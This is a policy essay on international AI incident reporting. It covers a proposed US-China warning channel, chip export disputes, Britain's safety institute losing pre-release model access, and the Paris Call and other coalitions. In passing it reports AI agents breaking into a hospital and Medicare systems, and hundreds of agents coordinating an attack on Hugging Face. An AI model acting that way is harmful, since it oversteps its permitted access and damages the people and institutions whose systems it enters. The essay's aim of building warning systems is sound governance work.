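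The proposal's limits would be the hardest part to apply. Elmgren and Koh would exclude clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state, since neither government will discuss its own espionage on a safety line. But when a hospital's records lock up, nobody knows at first whether the cause is a runaway AI agent, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service. If officials had to rule out an attack before using the channel, they couldn't use it when a mistaken suspicion is most dangerous. The two governments could agree to send the first message before anyone knows the cause, and to move the matter elsewhere if it turns out to be an attack.

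The dialogue could also try to prevent incidents. Gilad Abiri argued in Caixin in late November that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's interest in testing methods. But a common release standard would be much harder to negotiate than a list of contacts, and the governments shouldn't delay the list until they agree on a standard.

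### Secrets, containment and chips

A useful warning has to describe some of what happened, and American officials have reason to worry about what that would reveal. Suppose the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead. A full American account would have revealed to Beijing that hundreds of agents could work together on an attack, and that nearly all of them ran on a model OpenAI hadn't released. The worry is greater because American developers already accuse Chinese developers of copying their models. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted copying attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

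But at first, as in the Medicare case, the victim needs only enough information to search its own logs and to know whether the agent is still active. It would learn little about the model from this information, though the break-in itself shows some skill. The two governments could agree on a form that asks only for this information, and leave any discussion of causes to a later meeting, after each side has had time to remove sensitive details.

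American officials also fear that China would demand concessions in return for taking part, as Elmgren and Koh say it has done with earlier channels. Elmgren and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to feel about equally at risk, because neither can then treat the channel as a favour to the other. They see some signs of this in the alarm that Anthropic's Mythos model caused among officials in Washington and experts in China, and in China's 2025 emergency plan, which lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. Washington may also feel less need to guard every detail while it believes it is ahead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve the talks. If so, Trump might become less willing as China catches up.

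China, in turn, worries that the United States uses safety and security as reasons to hold it back. Washington has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent computing power from data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November extended the restrictions to these rentals. Some data centres that already provide large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies will need American permission to continue after 17 February 2027.

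The rule may considerably delay new Chinese models. People familiar with Zhipu and Moonshot said that Zhipu's next main model could slip into 2027, and that the gap between Moonshot's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power, according to VOA. On 1 December, China's commerce ministry called the American rules an attempt to suppress the country's AI development (HK01, a Hong Kong news site). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman warned of a "technological iron curtain", according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

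The suspicion that the United States wants to hold China back has some basis, because its chip controls slow down some Chinese developers and American officials openly want to stay ahead. Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, insists that the United States is "not pursuing the strangulation of China". But the suspicion is a much weaker objection to a channel for reporting incidents. A Chinese hospital would lose nothing by learning sooner about a runaway American AI agent, and China wouldn't have to accept any limit on its models in return. China also uses export controls for security reasons, and has proposed them for Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

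The United States and China have good reason to keep chips out of the incident talks. They are unlikely to settle their dispute over chips soon, and AI agents will go on breaking into computers in the meantime. The Geneva meeting showed how easily that dispute can take over a discussion of safety. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said in September that controls on chips and chipmaking equipment were not on the agenda of the AI talks, Caixin reported.

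But China might take the channel more seriously if it were part of a larger deal that included chips, and the United States would then have more to offer in exchange for firm duties to report. Under a larger deal, though, each side could suspend the warnings to pressure the other over trade. Chan thinks a grand bargain on AI is very unlikely for now anyway.

Leaving chips off the agenda may not be enough to protect the channel. The AI dialogue currently takes place within the trade talks, and the same two men lead both, so a breakdown in the trade talks would leave it without a forum. A dispute unrelated to AI could also do damage, as Pelosi's visit to Taiwan did to the talks on safety at sea. More encouragingly, Trump and Xi met in November on the day the new computing rule took effect, and the two countries' naval officers were talking in Shanghai that same week.

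The chip controls may even make the channel more important. As Chinese developers move from rented foreign data centres to Huawei chips at home, foreign companies will see less of the developers' work, and the United States would rely more on Beijing to report Chinese incidents.

### A government can't report what it doesn't know

The United States and China can each pass on only what they learn from their own companies, and neither government has a reliable way to learn about incidents. American developers have no general federal duty to report them. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents apply to the operator of the damaged network, but do not clearly apply to the developer of the AI agent that caused the damage. If a Chinese agent disrupted an American hospital, the Chinese government might therefore learn of it from the US government rather than from the agent's developer.

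No government could have used a hotline to warn Australia in roughly the first seven weeks after the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI itself apparently didn't know about it yet. A government that called Washington in July to ask about the intruder might have received a sincere but mistaken denial.

Between the United States and China, such a denial could do more harm than silence. If an American official said that the agent wasn't American and Chinese investigators later proved that it was, Beijing might conclude that the United States had lied to hide an attack. Elmgren and Koh warn that poor visibility at home could cause such misperceptions. It would be safer for the government to reply first that it doesn't know yet, list the developers it has asked, and set a time for the next call.

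Each government can answer the other only if it requires developers to report serious incidents, staffs an office around the clock, and can make a developer check its logs within hours. Elmgren and Koh would start negotiating the channel before all this is in place, because the negotiations will take time too. This seems right for the contact list and the definitions. But if the two governments announce a working channel before they can get prompt answers from their own companies, each may read too much into the other's silence.

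Some Chinese experts support mandatory incident reporting, including some who oppose slowing AI down. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, said development matters most, but he favoured restricting systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. These systems are the most likely to cause an incident worth reporting abroad.

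### What unofficial talks add

Scholars, scientists and former officials from the two countries also meet unofficially, in what diplomats call Track Two talks. The participants can't commit their governments to anything, so they can discuss ideas that an official would need permission to raise. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run such talks on AI and national security since 2019. Among other things, the participants have worked on a shared glossary, because words like "incident" and "control" can mean different things in English and Chinese.

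Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brings together leading computer scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. At a meeting in Venice in September 2024, they called for international agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, including incident reporting. Trump and Xi agreed on an incident channel two years later. The scientists may have helped make the idea familiar to both governments, but the attacks and break-ins of 2026 gave the leaders a more pressing reason to act on it.

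Unofficial talks can also continue when official ones stop, although Chinese participants still need their government to tolerate the talks. Many of these participants, like Gao, also have official roles, which puts them in a better position to pass on what they hear but probably makes them less free to disagree with official policy. Nobody at these meetings can share classified information or order a company to open its logs.

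State officials could also experiment with cooperation. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that cooperation might be slow at the federal level and that California could go first. California law already requires developers to report some incidents, and several of the largest developers are based there. But a state can't make a treaty with China, and it would need the federal government's help to judge whether a warning was safe to send.

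Track Two participants could rehearse a warning now, which officials would find awkward to do themselves. Gomez and colleagues recommend testing their criteria in tabletop exercises, in which people act out an emergency on paper. An American and a Chinese team could take the hospital case and write the messages they would send after two, ten and thirty hours. Each team would then mark every sentence in the other's messages that it might have read as a threat or a lie.

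## How have disputes and competition changed who takes part?

American and Chinese officials are likely to distrust each other's warnings, but in 2026 disputes also disrupted sharing between close allies. A dispute can shut a party out of an arrangement, delay its access to information that others already have, or lead its partners to tell it less while the arrangement formally continues. Governments that dislike one forum may also set up a rival one. These problems need different remedies. For example, inviting an institute to every meeting does little to help if it receives models only after their release.

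### Britain's wait for American models

The British institute, AISI, tests American models before release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In early June 2026, an executive order let US agencies see certain advanced models before any other "trusted partner". Developers take part voluntarily, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*.

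On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred everyone except American nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains that the ban covered foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders in allied countries. Anthropic took the models offline but disputed that the government's security concern justified this. Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

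The next dispute was over testing. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, which has relaxed safeguards, and gave access only to a group of American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The EU's cybersecurity agency didn't have access either. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad as soon as possible.

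On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give Britain's AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. An unnamed senior official said the US government wanted to secure American systems first and had the same policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

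Anthropic appears to have complied, but it is unclear when the White House made the request. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before Politico's report, so it may have had another reason to withhold the model from AISI. OpenAI did give AISI GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in early September, as AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee. This would fit the American policy if US agencies had already tested Astra. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). OpenAI declined to comment on the request, and it is unclear whether it withheld these two models.

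The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the US administration had reversed its decision on Britain's testing of AI models. The reversal followed lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

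The next day, Narayan said AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example doesn't show that either had resumed sharing. He acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

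### What voluntary access can't guarantee

AISI had no legal right to test the models, and the White House apparently had no legal power to enforce its request. Either company could have refused, but refusing would have risked angering a government that had cut off all of Anthropic's foreign users in June. By August, the administration was also reportedly deciding which organisations could join the two companies' early-access programmes, although the White House called participation voluntary (The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). Voluntary access therefore depends on the developer's government as well as the developer.

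The American argument has some merit. A model that is good at finding software flaws could help an attacker, and the United States has good reason to want its own systems repaired before more people can use the model. But AISI's tests can reveal dangers that American agencies miss. The two countries' institutes tested models together in 2024, so the United States could have had early access without making Britain wait.

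If the US government insists on testing first, a time limit on its head start would reduce the damage. Suppose a developer plans to release a model six weeks after finishing it, and American agencies need four weeks for their tests. AISI would have only two weeks left, and the developer might not have time to fix the problems AISI found. If AISI automatically received the model after ten days, it would have more than four weeks.

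In November, a committee of British MPs listed the lack of statutory powers to access models among ten weaknesses in Britain's safeguards, and recommended a stronger remedy, a new regulator separate from AISI that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Such a regulator would give Britain some leverage over a company that wants British customers, but much less in the case of a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations. If the US government prohibited a developer from sharing a model, British law couldn't override that.

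Outsiders may not notice that an institute has lost access. In January 2026, an MP asked whether AISI had received the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release. Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Computer Weekly reported that a committee had worried in 2024 that developers weren't keeping their promise of early access, and had asked the government to say which models AISI had tested.

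Every six months, AISI could publish a list of the models it had tested and how many days before release it had received each one. Parliament would then learn if AISI lost access without waiting for a leak. Developers would reveal little by agreeing to this, whereas publishing the results of every test might make them less willing to share.

### The Paris Call

Britain's difficulties gave other countries a reason to seek commitments directly from developers. On 9 November, President Macron brought governments and companies together for the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it. So did Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia and four civil society groups, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri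 güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The declaration is open to new signatories.

The developers agreed to help qualified independent experts test their models and to set up ways to shut the models down. The signatories promised to strengthen early warnings about serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control, and to consider a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation. ABC Color reported that governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels and clarify who is liable for large-scale cross-border harm. The French presidency's announcement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

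These promises are vague. A developer could probably keep the promise on testing by using only evaluators from its own country, so Anthropic might have been able to keep it while withholding Mythos 5.1 from AISI. The promise of early warnings may not cover victims in countries that haven't signed, such as Australia. It is also unclear who decides when a developer must shut a model down. A company that finds its agent inside a foreign network has good reason to stop it at once, but much less reason to suspend a profitable model that runs thousands of other agents.

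BetaKit noted that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Amazon is also missing from the list, so half of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone aren't on the list either, although their representatives took part in the meeting, as did the US Treasury secretary. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but said that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models. Britain wants to pursue international standards through the G20, the group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027.

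The companies made many of the most useful commitments, so the absence of other governments matters less than it might seem. The six countries that signed the Paris Call have about 140 million people, less than 2 percent of the world's population, while people almost everywhere use OpenAI's models. But the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are based, did not sign. If the US government asked one of these companies to withhold a model or a warning, the Paris Call would give the company no legal reason to refuse.

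A company can also share tests without signing a public declaration. Google let Singapore's institute test a model in an enclave in 2026, and AISI is testing Google's newest model. Google and Meta signed the White House accord on safety measures. They may prefer separate arrangements to a public declaration on which foreign governments could later base binding rules.

The Paris Call has far fewer signatories than the declaration from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which 61 countries and regional blocs signed, including China. The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration. Britain said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions of national security, while the United States reportedly disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and inclusivity, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The Paris Call is newer and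 more practical, and it includes companies. It may have fewer signatories partly because they are expected to do more.

### Washington chooses its partners

The United States has rejected global rules on AI while making its own agreements with other countries. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi Jinping called for China and the United States to coordinate on preventing security risks (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). The two countries had already agreed on an incident channel.

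Four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which aims to protect the technology, energy and transport that AI depends on. The State Department said that no country could secure these alone, according to A News. The partners will set up working groups on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security. The declaration is mainly about who supplies AI, but the security group could eventually exchange incident reports.

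| | The Network | Paris Call, 9 November | San Francisco Declaration, 15 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | Yes |
| Japan | Yes | No | Yes |
| Canada | Yes | Yes | No |
| France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Netherlands | Through the EU | Yes | Expected to sign later |
| India | No | No | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No | Yes |
| China | No | No | No |

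None of the six governments behind the Paris Call was among the first ten to sign the San Francisco Declaration. This lack of overlap makes it harder to run one reporting system for everyone, but it doesn't prove that two hostile blocs are forming, since the declarations cover different subjects and the Netherlands was expected to join both.

Trump's position is more consistent than it looks. He objects to rules that a large group of countries could use to restrict American companies, and prefers agreements in which Washington chooses the partners and the subject. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes advanced models, chips and infrastructure as new ways for the United States to influence its allies. Partners in such a system will get access partly in return for contributions such as chip factories, energy or investment.

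This is a poor way to decide who gets a warning, though it may work for choosing supply chain partners. If a faulty agent enters a hospital in Kenya, the hospital needs to know, regardless of what Kenya can offer the US government. Warnings will also be less useful if governments suspect that getting them depends on how trade negotiations are going.

The US government's priorities began to change well before the disputes of 2026. In *Navigating the new reality of international AI policy* (2025), the policy analysts Fuelle and Lang described how governments had turned towards winning a national "AI race" since the start of that year. Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own. Fuelle and Lang still thought governments could cooperate on testing, because businesses need to trust AI before they will adopt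 it. The Network's continued work supports their view, although its members have had to concentrate on measurement and avoid more political subjects.

### Who is outside the Network

The Network has ten members, and many countries with major developers or large numbers of users aren't among them. China is the most important of these absent countries, and people around the world use models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot. The Network grew out of a statement that a group of mostly allied governments signed in Seoul in May 2024, when the United States was already restricting chip exports to China. Members would probably also speak less freely about cyberattacks or weapons if Chinese officials were present.

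The members can mostly still test Chinese models without China's participation, because several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The American institute evaluated DeepSeek's models in 2025 without sharing membership of any joint body with China. Outsiders learn much less about Chinese developers' internal models, or about incidents that happen before release. It is therefore easier to run joint tests without China than to run an incident-reporting system without it.

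India announced its own AI safety institute in January 2025, two months after the Network's launch, but still hasn't joined the Network. It evidently isn't avoiding American-led groups, since it has signed the San Francisco Declaration. Its absence makes the Network's tests worse, because Indian evaluators would be well placed to correct the automatic judges' mistakes in Hindi and Telugu.

The United Arab Emirates develops its own models and is building large data centres, but it isn't in the Network either. Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria have many users but much less capacity to test advanced models. Countries like these may have no suitable institute to represent them, so money and training would probably help them more than an invitation.

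Two members can keep working together when the larger group is divided. In May 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that it and its Australian counterpart had agreed to collaborate on best practices in evaluation and share research findings. Such agreements are quick to make, but they favour countries that already have something to exchange. They also can't make up for a lack of access to models. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* quotes the policy analyst Keegan McBride, who called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". That may be too pessimistic, given how soon Washington reportedly changed its mind, but Australia and Canada couldn't have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1.

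### Suspended from technical bodies

Political disputes have led technical organisations to exclude members before. FIRST, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, has connected the people who deal with cyberattacks at companies and governments since 1990. In September 2019, it suspended the Chinese company Huawei because the United States had restricted technology exports to the company. FIRST has members from all over the world, but it is incorporated in the United States and has to obey American law.

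The suspension also affected people outside the dispute. Phone companies in Europe, Africa and Asia used Huawei equipment, so their networks could stay vulnerable for longer if Huawei heard about a flaw later. Similarly, if an AI forum suspended a Chinese developer whose models ran in Brazilian hospitals, those hospitals could lose a source of warnings.

The restrictions on Huawei also left engineers from American companies unsure what they could legally discuss in standards meetings that Huawei attended, and some stopped contributing. In June 2020, the Commerce Department issued a rule that let them share certain technology in standards bodies without a licence. An AI forum could ask governments in advance for a similar exemption covering basic information about incidents.

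In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended all its member teams from Russia and Belarus. This is easier to defend as a security measure, because member teams exchange information about attacks and defences, and they had good reason to worry that a Russian team might have to pass it to its government. A legal exemption can't solve this problem, because the members no longer trust each other.

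Taiwan's exclusion from the World Health Organization (WHO) shows how much limited membership matters. China considers Taiwan part of its territory and opposes its participation. Taiwan attended the WHO's annual assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on better terms with Beijing, but hasn't received an invitation since. An observer that needs a new invitation every year can lose its place without a vote to remove it.

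Taiwan has also had a contact point under the WHO's rules on disease outbreaks since 2009. On 31 December 2019, its officials emailed the WHO to ask about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. They later said that their mention of isolated patients should have alerted the WHO to possible spread between people. The WHO replied that the email hadn't mentioned such spread. Taiwan also complained that the WHO didn't pass its information on to other governments. The contact point let Taiwan send a message, but it didn't ensure that the WHO would follow it up or forward it.

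### Small groups or wide membership?

Small groups are better at keeping secrets. If each member independently has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a dangerous test result, a group of five has about a 5 percent chance of at least one leak in a year, and a group of thirty has about a 26 percent chance. Small groups can also more easily notice members who never contribute, which makes a threat to exclude them more credible. They can agree on a test in days, while a large group may spend months on the wording.

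A group of close allies will miss incidents elsewhere, and its tests may work badly in languages its members don't speak. Other countries may conclude that the group exists to protect its members' lead, and set up their own forum. In 2025, China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with its headquarters in Shanghai. Having rival forums can be useful if one breaks down, but it may also mean that a developer has to describe the same incident under several definitions. The Paris Call draws on the Network's work to limit this duplication.

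The case for a small group is strongest for dangerous test results and weakest for basic warnings, which mostly help the victim. It would therefore make sense to offer different kinds of membership for different kinds of information.

| Membership | What the member receives | What it contributes | Who might join this way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Methods, unpublished results and details of incidents | The same, plus staff and tests | Institutes whose governments already trust each other with secrets |
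| Observer | Methods and access to open meetings | Translations, comments and reviewers | India, or a country that is building an institute |
| Incident-only | Warnings about incidents that affect it | Warnings about its own developers' incidents | China, or a country with no institute |

Observer status would suit the Network's work on methods. India could help design and score tests in Hindi before deciding whether to join fully. The Network would have to discuss sensitive results in separate closed meetings, because full members would say less with observers present. To avoid Taiwan's problem, it could admit observers for five-year terms and require a vote to remove one.

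Incident-only membership would be more useful for China. It would require a staffed contact point, a short form and a promise to reply, but no access to other countries' tests. American officials might object that China would receive warnings and send none. But the United States would give up little by sending a basic warning, and it could still withhold the deeper technical lessons until China shared some of its own.

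This type of membership should also continue when a government is suspended from everything else. FIRST's members had reasons to stop sharing sensitive information with Russian teams in 2022, but they could still have had reason to warn a Russian hospital that its systems were under attack. An AI forum could put this in its rules before any particular government faces suspension.

Even full membership doesn't guarantee a warning. Australia belonged to both the Network and the Five Eyes at the time of the Medicare breach, but neither gave OpenAI an obvious person to call. A list of incident contacts would have to be available to developers as well as governments, and someone would have to check regularly that the people on it still answer.
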